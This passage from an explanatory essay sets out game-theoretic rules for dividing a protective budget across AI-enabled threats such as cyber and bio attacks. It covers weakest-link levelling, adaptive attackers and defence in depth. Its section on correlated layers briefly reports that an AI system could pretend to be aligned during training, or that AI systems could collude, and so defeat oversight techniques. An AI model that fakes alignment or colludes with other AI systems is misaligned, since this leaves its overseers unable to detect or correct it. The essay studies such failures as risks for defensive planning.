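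Cromwell and Drozd minimise a sum of this kind, which lets them give targets different values. Spending on a target rises less than proportionally with its value, because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. If an attack on the chemical plant would do ten times as much damage as one on the bridge, the plant's share of the $1 billion rises only 2.3-fold.

### Dependence between threats

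AI-enabled threats may not be independent. One capable model could help both a hacker and someone trying to make a virus, and a war could raise every risk at once. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that researchers typically treat existential risks as nearly independent, and so ask which risk is biggest and divide the work into separate causes. Rausand warns that the standard definition of Birnbaum importance can't be used when components share causes of failure.

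How much this matters depends on the kind of dependence. Suppose the planner doesn't know how dangerous AI will be, and thinks it equally likely that the virus and grid risks are both 18% or both 2%. Each risk still averages 10%. The chance of at least one breach is 18.4%, compared with 19% if the risks were independent. Shared uncertainty makes it more likely that both breaches happen or neither does, but when breaches are rare it has little effect on the chance of at least one.

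A common cause that breaks every defence regardless of spending also leaves the best split unchanged. If such an event has a 2% chance of occurring in the two-threat example, the total risk is 9.2% with the best split and 10.6% with the levelled one. The planner may also want to spend some money on preventing the common cause.

Levelling the risks is the right policy when a common cause tests all the domains on one scale and always breaches the weakest first, as the sea does on Anarchia. The chance of catastrophe then equals the largest of the separate risks. In the two-threat example, that would be 4.5% with levelled risks and 5.9% with the split that is best for independent threats. A general increase in danger from AI might behave partly like this if every domain failed above some level of attacker skill. But skill at hacking and skill at virology would have to rise together, and the planner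 would have to know how the two correspond.

One threat can also increase another. A theft of laboratory data might fall short of a catastrophe but make an engineered virus easier to build. If some spending on cyber defence removes one point of cyber risk and also 0.3 points of biological risk, the planner should credit it with 1.3 points. This can justify spending more on a domain that is already well protected. The knock-on effects of a full breach don't matter if any such breach is catastrophic, because the catastrophe has already happened.

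### Harms that compound

Harms may also make each other worse. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) asks how much of its consumption a society would give up to prevent disasters that destroy part of its wealth. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. If people faced only one, they would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. If the other were also going to happen, they would give up 40% to avert the first, because they would expect to be poorer and a further halving would hurt them more. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. If averting each catastrophe cost 35% of consumption, society would do best to avert only one.

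A planner can't simply add up benefits on that scale. Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there aren't too many. Most protective budgets are small in this sense, but the catastrophes they are meant to prevent are large.

Compounding doesn't in itself favour levelling. Suppose that in the two-threat example one breach does one unit of harm, but two breaches together do ten. The expected harm is then p₁ + p₂ + 8p₁p₂, which is 0.081 with the unequal split and 0.106 with levelled risks, a wider gap than without compounding. The extra harm occurs only if both breaches happen, and the cheapest way to prevent that is to spend more on the threat whose risk falls fastest with spending.

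## When an attacker chooses the least protected domain

After the Irish Republican Army bombed a Brighton hotel in the 1980s and failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, who was staying there, it warned the British, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, quote the statement to explain why a government may treat all its possible targets as one weakest-link system, especially if voters expect it to stop every attack. Independent threats can also have this any-breach structure, in which one success is enough. But the IRA could also choose its target, which restores the weakest-link rule.

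An adaptive attacker observes or guesses the defences and strikes where success is most likely. Suppose one such attacker is behind both threats in the earlier two-threat example, where the planner has four units to allocate, and that the attacker can make only one attempt. Each risk is then the attacker's chance of success in that domain. The attacker picks the domain with the larger chance, so the chance of catastrophe is the larger of the two risks, not their sum.

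The best split for independent threats left risks of 1.5% in the first domain and 5.9% in the second. An adaptive attacker would choose the second domain and have a 5.9% chance of success. If the planner instead equalizes the risks by spending 0.8 on the first domain and 3.2 on the second, the attacker's chance is 4.5% in either domain.

The argument for levelling depends on the attacker having to choose between domains. If the attacker can make one attempt in each domain, the any-breach formula applies again, and the chance of at least one success is 7.3% against the unequal split and 8.8% against the levelled one. If the attacker can make both attempts in the same domain, with independent chances of success, both will go to the weaker domain. The chance of at least one success then rises to 11.5% against the unequal split but stays at 8.8% against the levelled one. Levelling therefore works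 better against an attacker with limited effort who can move it freely between domains.

### The levelling procedure

The planner's aim is now to minimise the largest residual risk, which game theorists call a minimax criterion. The procedure is simple:

1. Estimate the attacker's chance of success in each domain with the defences already in place.
2. Spend on the most exposed domain until its risk falls to that of the next most exposed.
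3. Spend on both, keeping their risks equal, until they match the third.
4. Continue in the same way until the money runs out.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker would have a 12% chance of success in cyber, 6% in biology and 2% in mass persuasion. Each $10 million spent on cyber defence halves the risk there, and each $20 million spent on biodefence halves the risk in biology. The first $10 million goes to cyber defence, which lowers its risk to 6%. After that, every further $30 million halves both risks, with $10 million going to cyber defence and $20 million to biodefence, so a total of $40 million brings both down to 3%.

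Persuasion gets nothing from this budget because an attacker already has a lower chance of success there than in the other two domains. It would get its first dollar only once risk in the others had also fallen to 2%, which takes about $57.5 million. A domain should get nothing if its risk without new money is below the level to which the budget can reduce the others. This holds even if protection there is very cheap. Removing the whole persuasion risk for a single dollar would not affect an attacker who was going to choose cyber or biology anyway.

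The opposite problem arises when spending can't improve a domain past a certain point. If no amount of spending could get the cyber risk below 5%, the planner should stop at 5% in biology too. Further biodefence would be wasted against this attacker, and the planner would do better to look for ways to catch the attacker before an attack.

Giving every place the same amount of money does not level risk. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, criticises the formula the United States Congress used to divide counterterrorism grants among the states. The formula guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total, so about 40% of the money was split equally, regardless of size, risk or need. A separate programme for the largest and most endangered cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Spreading money this way gives some of it to places an attacker would probably have ignored and leaves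 less for the places an attacker would choose.

### Chance against strategy

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how best to allocate money against risks from chance and risks from an adversary. It assumes linear impact functions, under which each dollar spent at a site has a constant effect there. The best policy against chance is to focus on the priority sites where money has the highest impact, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread the money to lower the potential damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. The paper finds that proportional allocation, though common in practice, is optimal in neither case.

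Suppose an attack would cause expected damage of $60 million at one site or $50 million at another. The planner has $22 million to spend on protection, and each million spent reduces the expected damage by $1 million at the first site or $2 million at the second.

| Spending on first / second site | Damage at first | Damage at second | Expected damage if a coin toss picks the site | Expected damage if an attacker picks it |
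|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 22 (focused) | 60 | 6 | 33 | 60 |
| 12 / 10 (proportional) | 48 | 30 | 39 | 48 |
| 18 / 4 (levelled) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

*All amounts in millions of dollars.*

The focused budget does best against chance, followed by proportional spending and then the levelled budget, and this order reverses against an attacker. The levelled budget also gives most of the money to the site where each million achieves less, as the minimum rule did with constant returns.

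### Powell's four settings

The political scientist Robert Powell treated the problem more generally in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), which studies a government facing a strategic adversary in four settings.

In the baseline setting, the sites are independent in the sense that money spent at one has no effect on the defences of any other. Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, set out the version with two sites. The expected loss at a site is the product of three things: the probability q that the attacker strikes there, the loss L if the attack succeeds, and the site's vulnerability v, which is the probability that an attack succeeds and which falls as the government spends more. A government that took the q's as fixed would minimise

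q₁L₁v₁ + q₂L₂v₂

by spending until the last dollar reduced the expected loss equally at both sites. That is the rule for chance risks. But the attacker chooses the q's, and as the first site becomes safer the attacker turns to the second. The government therefore has to work out its own best spending and the attacker's best choice together. Powell's method is to minimise the attacker's expected gain.

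In the two-threat example, the attacker is indifferent between the domains once the planner has equalised the risks. Suppose the attacker then strikes the first domain 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Money is four times as effective in the first domain, but the attacker strikes there a quarter as often, so the last dollar does the same good in both. Neither side could do better by changing its plan. This holds even if the attacker can't see the defences, provided it can work out what a sensible planner would do.

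Sandler and Siqueira draw another result from Powell's baseline. If a site becomes harder to defend at the margin, the government needs to strengthen its defences there, because the attacker would otherwise take advantage. With chance risks, it can make sense to spend money elsewhere when it becomes less effective at one site.

In the second setting, the government can also pay for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. It should divide its money so that the last dollar spent on these measures does as much good as the last dollar spent on protecting individual sites.

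The third setting combines strategic and nonstrategic threats. Powell's example is public health, which both bioterrorists and natural outbreaks can endanger. Money spent on vaccines helps against natural disease even if the terrorists switch to something else, so its value doesn't depend only on the attacker's choice.

In the fourth setting, the government is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. It can no longer predict how they will respond to a given set of defences, so it has to weigh their possible responses by probability.

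### When both sides have budgets

So far, the attacker's chance of success has been fixed for a given level of defence. In a contest, the attacker also has a budget, and the more the attacker spends on a target, the more protection that target needs. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Keith Paarporn and Jason Marden published in March 2026, builds on work by Kovenock and Roberson and gives the solution for a defender who must hold every target. The defender has a budget X and the attacker a budget Y to divide among n identical targets, and whoever commits more to a target wins it. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average, so it may spend more on one occasion if it spends less on another.

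If both sides play as well as they can, the probability that every target holds is:

- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY

With n targets, the defender does exactly as well as it would against an attacker with n times the budget in an ordinary contest, where each target counts separately. If the attacker's budget is 1 and there are five targets, a defender's budget of 10 gives 75% security. With ten targets, the same budget gives 50%, and the defender needs 20 to get back to 75%.

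The formula follows from the two sides' strategies. In the case with five targets, the defender draws a random amount between 0 and 4 and spends that same amount on every target, which averages 2 per target, or 10 in total. The attacker does nothing half the time. Otherwise, it picks one target at random and spends a random amount between 0 and 4 on it, so it spends 1 on average across all contests. Since both amounts come from the same range, the attacker wins half of these strikes, or a quarter of all contests.

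The attacker gains nothing by spreading its effort across targets, because every target has the same protection and only the largest single effort matters. Being unpredictable helps the defender considerably. If the defender always spent exactly 2 on each target, the attacker could spend slightly more than 2 on one of them nearly half the time and win each time it did. Security would then fall from 75% to little more than 50%.

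The 75% figure also depends on the attacker's ability to save up for a large strike. If the attacker could never spend more than 1, a defender who put 2 on every target would be completely safe. But the number of targets would still matter, since the defender would need a budget at least n times the attacker's to match it on all n targets.

The contest in Arce and colleagues has a similar solution, although their attacker has two kinds of weapon, a conventional one and one that costs less for the damage it does but comes only in whole units. The attacker strikes at most one target and sometimes none. Bier reaches the related conclusion that, as the number of places to defend grows, lowering the attacker's chance of success remains worth the cost only if a limited number of them are valuable. A new technology that opens another domain to an existing attacker may therefore matter a good deal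 to a planner, even if the old domains are as well protected as before.

### Waiting for the attacker to find the weak link

Levelling requires the planner to know which domain is weakest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) examines what a defender should do without that knowledge. The defender owns an asset that faces several threats, each with its own defence, and knows only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs. In each round, the defender decides which defences to buy, and the attacker uses the cheapest attack that remains open, if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

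Böhme and Moore compare a static defender, who can buy defences only once, with a dynamic defender, who can add more after seeing attacks. In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a year, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each successive one $1,000 more.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought by static defender | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first by dynamic defender | Rounds with an attack |
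|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven attacks that cost $25,000 or less. With a little uncertainty, the static defender buys one more defence as insurance. With a lot, the static defender gives up, because it would probably spend the money in the wrong places. The dynamic defender starts with fewer defences and adds others in response to attacks. At an uncertainty of 1, this approach leads to more attacks but wastes less money, raising the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%.

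Böhme and Moore conclude that a company that suffers breaches may be following a sensible policy. However, they add that if defences need a large investment that can't be recovered, a moderately uncertain dynamic defender should buy more of them at the start. They also note that the model counts only the defender's own losses, so a company's best policy may still be bad for others harmed by a breach.

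The size of the loss is a bigger obstacle to using this policy against catastrophes. A defender can tolerate losing $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million in exchange for information. But if the first breach is the catastrophe, the defender has no later round in which to use what it revealed. A planner could still learn from failed attacks, small incidents or exercises in which friendly experts play the attacker, and keep some money in reserve to respond to them.

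### Evidence that attackers switch

The case for levelling depends largely on attackers changing targets, and the classic evidence that they do comes from aviation. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973. Sandler and Siqueira report that hijackings then fell steeply, while other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, rose sharply. Sandler and Enders documented this shift in a series of statistical studies.

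Mathews and Lowenberg (2012) give more examples in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*. When governments improved security at embassies, terrorists could switch to kidnapping. As officials and soldiers became harder to attack, terrorists increasingly attacked businesses and private individuals.

Payment fraud shows the same pattern. When British banks replaced signatures with chip cards and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as did domestic losses from lost and stolen cards. The banks had predicted both declines, but criminals adapted faster than they expected. According to Böhme and Moore, fraudsters took cloned British cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without presenting a card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began to issue card readers that check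 PINs for online transactions. Criminals who run networks of hijacked computers behave similarly, concentrating on the most careless internet providers and moving on when a provider cleans up or shuts down.

These cases are good evidence that attackers respond to defences, but a shift in attacks doesn't mean the original defence achieved nothing. Some would-be hijackers may have given up, and others may have turned to attacks that did less harm. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks can be a sign of a successful defence. Attackers who lose access to their preferred targets can also switch to something more difficult but deadlier.

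The attackers in these cases also switched to fairly similar crimes. A group that can hijack an aircraft probably has most of what it needs to take hostages on the ground, and a thief with stolen card details can use them abroad or online. Moving from computer intrusion to virology would require different knowledge, equipment and accomplices. The historical evidence therefore gives stronger support for levelling protection among targets that the same people could attack than for levelling it across all domains.

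### Attackers with preferences

An attacker may care about more than the chance of success. A terrorist group, for example, might prefer a famous building to a more vulnerable but obscure one. The defender should then consider the attacker's expected gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value the attacker places on success. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, showed that a defender who moves first should still minimise the attacker's best expected gain, even if the two sides value the sites differently. If several sites then offer the attacker the same gain, the attacker strikes the one where the defender expects to lose least, because the defender could otherwise make that site slightly more attractive by moving a tiny amount of money away from it.

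Suppose the attacker in the two-threat example values success in the first domain twice as much as in the second, while a breach of either would be equally catastrophic for everyone else. The planner should spend about 1.35 on the first domain and 2.65 on the second, which leaves risks of 2.6% and 5.2% and gives the attacker the same expected gain in both. A tiny adjustment then makes the attacker prefer the first domain, so the chance of catastrophe is 2.6%. If the planner had equalized the risks instead, the attacker would still have chosen the first domain, but with a 4.5% chance of success.

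This advantage depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the attacker actually preferred the second domain, the chance of catastrophe would be 5.2%. With levelled risks, it is 4.5% whatever the attacker prefers. Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, recommends the minimax criterion when the defender is uncertain of the terrorists' intentions. Levelling can therefore be useful when the defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences, as well as when the attacker looks for the weakest point.

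The attacker's preferences also make it possible for a domain to be too secure, as Bier points out. Suppose the planner has set the risks at 2.6% and 5.2%, and a free improvement would then reduce the first risk to 2%. The attacker would switch to the second domain, and the chance of catastrophe would double to 5.2%. The planner should refuse the improvement unless they can also strengthen the second domain.

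In Bier's own model, the defender is unsure of the attacker's preferences but knows how likely each possibility is. Such a defender usually hedges, but it can be best to leave a target undefended if its loss would matter little to the defender, especially when the budget is tight. Mathews and Lowenberg find that this can be true even if the target might be attacked. They also find that a government that is certain which of two targets a terrorist values more should protect that target more heavily, even if the government itself values the other more.

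In Mathews and Lowenberg's model, a terrorist attacks only if some target offers an expected gain greater than the cost of attacking. The levelling procedure can therefore end once the planner has pushed the expected gain in every domain below that cost, because more protection brings no further benefit against this attacker.

Stronger protection could attract a few attackers. Bier mentions hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure systems, and Mathews and Lowenberg note that terrorists may gain prestige from hitting a heavily guarded site. Many other attackers dislike uncertainty. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe cite extensive research showing that terrorist groups are risk-averse, so they may accept a smaller success if it is more certain. But if every breach is worth the same to them, even very cautious attackers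 will choose the domain where they are most likely to succeed.

Protection may also change how hard the attacker tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, show that an attacker facing better defences may put in more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success, or less effort, because the attack has become less worthwhile. A planner who treats effort as fixed could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a defence will achieve.

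### Attackers with limited skills and information

Levelling assumes that the same attacker could strike in any domain. If one group can only hack and another can only make viruses, stronger protection in one domain won't push either group into the other. If the two groups act independently, their risks again add up, and the planner should return to comparing how much risk each dollar removes. The right rule therefore depends on the range of attacks each attacker could carry out, not on how many kinds of attack exist.

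Attackers may also be unable to see the defences. Arce and colleagues argue that defenders can usually hide their resources or move them at random too quickly for an attacker to adjust. They find it particularly implausible that someone attacking computer networks, transport or borders could observe everything first. But Zhuang and Bier cite the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that terrorists analyse defences and plan accordingly. Bier regards perfect observation as a cautious assumption, but not an extreme one when the defences are expensive, permanent structures.

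Poor information weakens the case for levelling only if it makes the attacker's choice close to random. If an uninformed attacker chose between the two domains by coin toss, the chance of catastrophe would be the average of the two risks, which is 3.7% with the split that was best for independent threats and 4.5% with levelled risks. But an attacker who guessed that the planner had chosen the split with unequal risks would attack the second domain and have a 5.9% chance of causing a catastrophe.

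In Bier's model, the defender prefers to make the allocation public, because an attacker who sees that one target is well protected may choose another whose loss would do less harm. Mathews and Lowenberg note that secrecy has advantages in later models where each side is uncertain about the other. Publicity helps most when it can divert the attack to a less damaging target. If a breach in any domain would be equally catastrophic, no such target exists, and a planner who has levelled the risks gains little by showing the attacker where the defences are.

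## When one success is enough: layers of defence and defences that cover every threat

An attacker who can choose among domains needs only one weak point. Within a single domain, the defender can have the advantage, because an attack that must get past several layers of defence fails if any one of them works. Engineers call this a redundant structure, or parallel system. It resembles the best-shot rule because one success is enough in both, but a planner who should spread the money under one may need to concentrate it under the other.

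### One good project or three fair ones

Suppose a government can fund either one drug project with a 60% chance of success or three smaller ones with a 40% chance each, and any drug that works will stop an engineered virus. A planner who applied the strict best-shot rule would choose the single project because it has the highest individual chance of success. But if the three smaller projects are independent, the chance that all of them fail is only 21.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the chance of at least one success is 78%. Even with only two of them, the chance would be 64%, still higher than the single project's.

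As with the anti-missile batteries, only the best result counts in the end. But before the results are known, a planner can consider only the largest single chance of success if the projects succeed and fail together, and not otherwise. Varian's city with several walls meets this condition, because an enemy who can climb the highest wall can climb the others too.

Putting all the money into one project can still be right when small projects are much less likely to succeed than large ones. If one large project has a 60% chance of success, three independent smaller projects do better only if each has a chance above about 26%. At 25% each, the chance of at least one success would be 58%, slightly below the large project's 60%.

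The failure chances of independent layers multiply, so their logarithms add. Redundancy is therefore another case of summation, like the any-breach structure, except that the planner adds the logarithms of failure chances instead of survival chances.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Security experts constantly recommend several layers of defence but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, they seldom work out what a layer is worth. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, do this for three broad layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive and recover from a global catastrophe. The chance p that a given threat causes extinction is

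p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g is the chance that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Halving c, g or e halves p, the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing proportional reductions instead of percentage points. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, p is 1%. Cutting e by five percentage points lowers p to 0.5%, while the same cut lowers p to 0.75% if made to c and 0.9% if made to g. A cut of a given number of points therefore helps most in the layer that is already strongest, whereas in an any-breach structure it helped most in the weakest domain.

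Money reduces the overall risk most when it goes to the layer whose chance of failure it can halve the most times. A chance of failure close to 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for instance, the catastrophe would almost certainly be global, and a response after the impact could do little about it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

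Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping the threat, they recommend funding all three if the budget is large enough. Suppose halving the risk for the first time costs $10 million through prevention, $15 million through response or $25 million through resilience, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A planner with $10 million should spend it all on prevention. A planner with $100 million can buy two halvings in prevention, two in response and one in resilience, which cuts the risk to 1/32 of its original level. Spent on prevention alone, the same budget would buy only three halvings, for $70 million, because a fourth would cost another $80 million.

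This advice depends on each halving of risk costing more than the last. In the earlier two-threat example, each unit of money removed a constant fraction of the remaining risk, 63% in one domain and 22% in the other, so the planner divided four units between the threats. But if the same curves describe two layers against one threat, all four units should go to the more effective layer. If each layer starts with a 50% chance of failure, this lowers the overall risk from 25% to about 0.5%, whereas dividing the money 1.9/2.1 leaves 2.2%. The usual diminishing returns, in which each dollar removes fewer percentage points than the last, are therefore a reason to spread money over threats but not necessarily over layers.

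One objection to giving the layers equal standing is that extinction is not the only outcome worth avoiding. With the chances above, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, 10% of a global one and 1% of extinction. Halving c halves all three, while halving e halves only the last and so does nothing for the people who would die in a catastrophe that humanity survives. A planner who cares about those deaths has an extra reason to spend on prevention, and to a lesser extent on response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' calculation leaves out this benefit because it covers only extinction.

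### Layers that fail together

The formula for p is correct even if the layers are not independent, because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But without independence, halving c may not halve p. For example, out of ten possible outbreaks, a response might always contain the eight ordinary ones and never the two severe ones. Preventing only the ordinary outbreaks would then cut c by 80% but raise g from 20% to 100%, so the chance of a global catastrophe would stay the same.

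Layers can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. They leave such interactions out of their calculation.

Shared weaknesses are a particular concern for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the ten add no protection.

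Dung and Mai then check seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques are relatively easy to add to current AI systems: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the conditions could defeat all three, and collusion between AI systems could also defeat the last two.

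Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only one of the seven conditions that threatens both is that a system generalises from its training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

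The planner should judge a layer by the share of the other layers' failures that it catches. For example, if an existing layer fails 10% of the time, adding a layer that fails 8% of the time, always in cases where the first one fails too, leaves an 8% chance that both fail. Adding an independent layer that fails 30% of the time leaves a 3% chance.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They use arguments to judge whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition, but they don't estimate how likely the condition is or how often it would defeat the technique. Their analysis gives good reason to doubt that the layers are independent, but it doesn't measure how far from independent they are.

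Software engineers have measured this in programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs by 27 programmers and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more failed on the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if the failures had been independent. The paper traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

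Redundancy still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed less than once on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that voting among three or five AI-written programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed. The figure was below 30% when one AI model wrote all the programs. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or instructions.

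*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same concern to companies that use AI to write, defend and test their software. If similar models do all three jobs, the tester may overlook exactly the mistakes the builder makes. Upgrading every layer to the best available model may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. Layers that work in different ways, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks, probably share fewer weaknesses than two AI models do.

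*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, offers a rough formula for partial dependence:

P = (chance that all layers fail if independent)^(1 − ρ) × (failure chance of the worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for layers that always fail together. In the drug example, the three projects' chance of at least one success falls from 78% at ρ = 0 to 64% at ρ = 0.5 and 40% at ρ = 1. The single 60% project becomes the better choice once ρ exceeds about 0.6. The formula only interpolates between the two extremes, and it is too pessimistic when the layers differ in strength, because even if their failures are perfectly correlated, an attack has to get past the strongest one.

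### One layer for every threat

A planner with several threats faces both structures at once. The risk from each threat is the product of its layers' chances of failure, and the total risk is roughly the sum of those risks if they are small and independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention this extension, with a separate c, g and e for each risk, but don't work out how to divide a budget in that case.

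Some defences add a layer against every threat. Controls on who may use the most capable AI models, for example, might stop a would-be attacker whether the target was a power grid or a population. Suppose that defences against specific threats leave risks of 4% in biology, 3% in cyber and 1% in mass persuasion. A broad layer that halves each risk would cut the total from 8% to 4%.

| Defences | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion | Total if threats are independent | Largest risk, for an attacker with one attempt |
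|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific defences only | 4% | 3% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| Broad layer stops 50% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 2% |
| Broad layer stops 60% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Broad layer stops 50%, biology risk cut by 20% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Broad layer stops 50%, biology risk cut by 40% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.5% |

Raising the broad layer's success rate from 50% to 60% cuts its chance of failure, and therefore every risk, by a fifth, which lowers the total by 0.8 percentage points. Biology makes up half of the total, so spending specific to biology would have to cut that risk by two fifths to do as much good. Persuasion makes up only an eighth, so even eliminating it would lower the total by just 0.5 points. The more evenly the total is divided among many threats, the harder it is for any specific defence to match a broad one.

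The comparison changes if a single attacker with one attempt can choose among the domains. Cutting the biological risk by 20% then does as much good as the better broad layer, because both lower the attacker's best chance from 2% to 1.6%. But spending on biology-specific defences stops helping once the risk left by those defences alone has fallen from 4% to 3%, because the attacker would then do equally well in cyber. If the broad layer stopped 70%, the attacker's best chance would be 1.2%. To match that with specific defences, the planner would have to cut the biological risk by 40% and the cyber risk by 20%. An attacker can't escape a broad layer that works equally well in all domains by switching between them.

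A broad layer may still not be worth its price, because ten more points of broad protection may cost far more than a 40% cut in one risk. The planner should compare how much the last million spent on each reduces risk, as Powell's planner does with border defence. The 50% figure must also apply to attacks that would have beaten the specific defences. Controls that stop half of all would-be attackers, but only a fifth of the skilled ones who could have succeeded, would lower the total from 8% to 6.4% rather than 4%.

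A broad layer could also fail everywhere at once, but this makes little difference to the chance of at least one breach. If the layer stopped every attack half the time and none the rest of the time, that chance would be 3.9%, about the same as if it stopped half of the attacks in each domain independently. Simultaneous failure matters more if several breaches together would do much more harm than the same breaches would separately.

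Some conditions weaken many defences at once, whereas a broad layer protects against many threats at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these conditions risk factors and give the example of a regional war that disrupts international cooperation. If such a war made prevention, response and resilience each a tenth more likely to fail, it would raise the risk from every threat by a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether reducing specific risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors does the most good per dollar.

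### Flexible defences that the planner must divide

Some defences work against several kinds of attack, but not all at the same time. A security team might be able to investigate both fraudulent emails and ransomware, but it can't use the same hour for both. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, by Faezeh Shojaeighadikolaei and Keith Paarporn, studies how to divide such resources.

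In their game, the defender has a fixed amount of each resource, and each resource has its own effectiveness against each attack type. Protection against one type is the sum of the resources assigned to it, weighted by effectiveness. The defender must withstand every type of attack, so the summation rule applies within a type and the weakest-link rule applies across types. The attacker has a separate budget for each type and can't move money between them.

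Let zᵢ be the average protection against type i and Yᵢ the attacker's average spending on it. The defender should divide the resources to make

α = Y₁/z₁ + Y₂/z₂ + … + Yₙ/zₙ

as small as possible. The chance of holding against every attack is then 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove this for two attack types when one resource is specialised and the other flexible. For more types they prove upper and lower bounds on the chance, which differed by less than 0.00000003 in a numerical test with five types.

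In their illustration, the attacker has a budget of 3 for the first attack type and 1 for the second. A specialist resource works only against the first type. A flexible one is fully effective against the second type and 80% effective against the first. The table applies their formula to a defender with eight units in total.

| Specialist / flexible units | Security if the flexible resource covers only the second type | Share of it that should go to the first type | Security with that share |
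|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 7 | 16% | 60% | 48% |
| 4 / 4 | 50% | 23% | 52% |
| 6 / 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Flexibility helps most when specialist resources are scarce, as Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn also find. With six specialist units, flexibility doesn't help, because the few flexible units are worth more against the second type, against which the specialists are useless.

In the first two rows, the attacker spends three times as much on the first attack type as on the second, but the best division gives the first only about 1.5 times as much protection. So when the attacker can't move money between attack types, a defender with a weakest-link objective doesn't have to equalise protection or match it to the attacker's budgets.

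Flexible resources are partly insurance, because the planner can reassign them after buying the wrong mix or when it doesn't know which attacks to expect. If the planner could choose the mix in advance, knew the attacker's budgets and paid the same price for every unit, the best choice would be about 5.1 specialist units and 2.9 flexible ones, with all the flexible units assigned to the second attack type. Security would then be 53%, higher than in any row of the table.

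A resource that covered both types at once would be worth much more. With one specialist unit and seven flexible ones, security would rise from 48% to 70% if the planner didn't have to divide the flexible units between the two types. Before paying extra for a defence because it works against many threats, a planner should therefore check whether using it against one leaves less of it for the others.

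## When many parties must supply the protection

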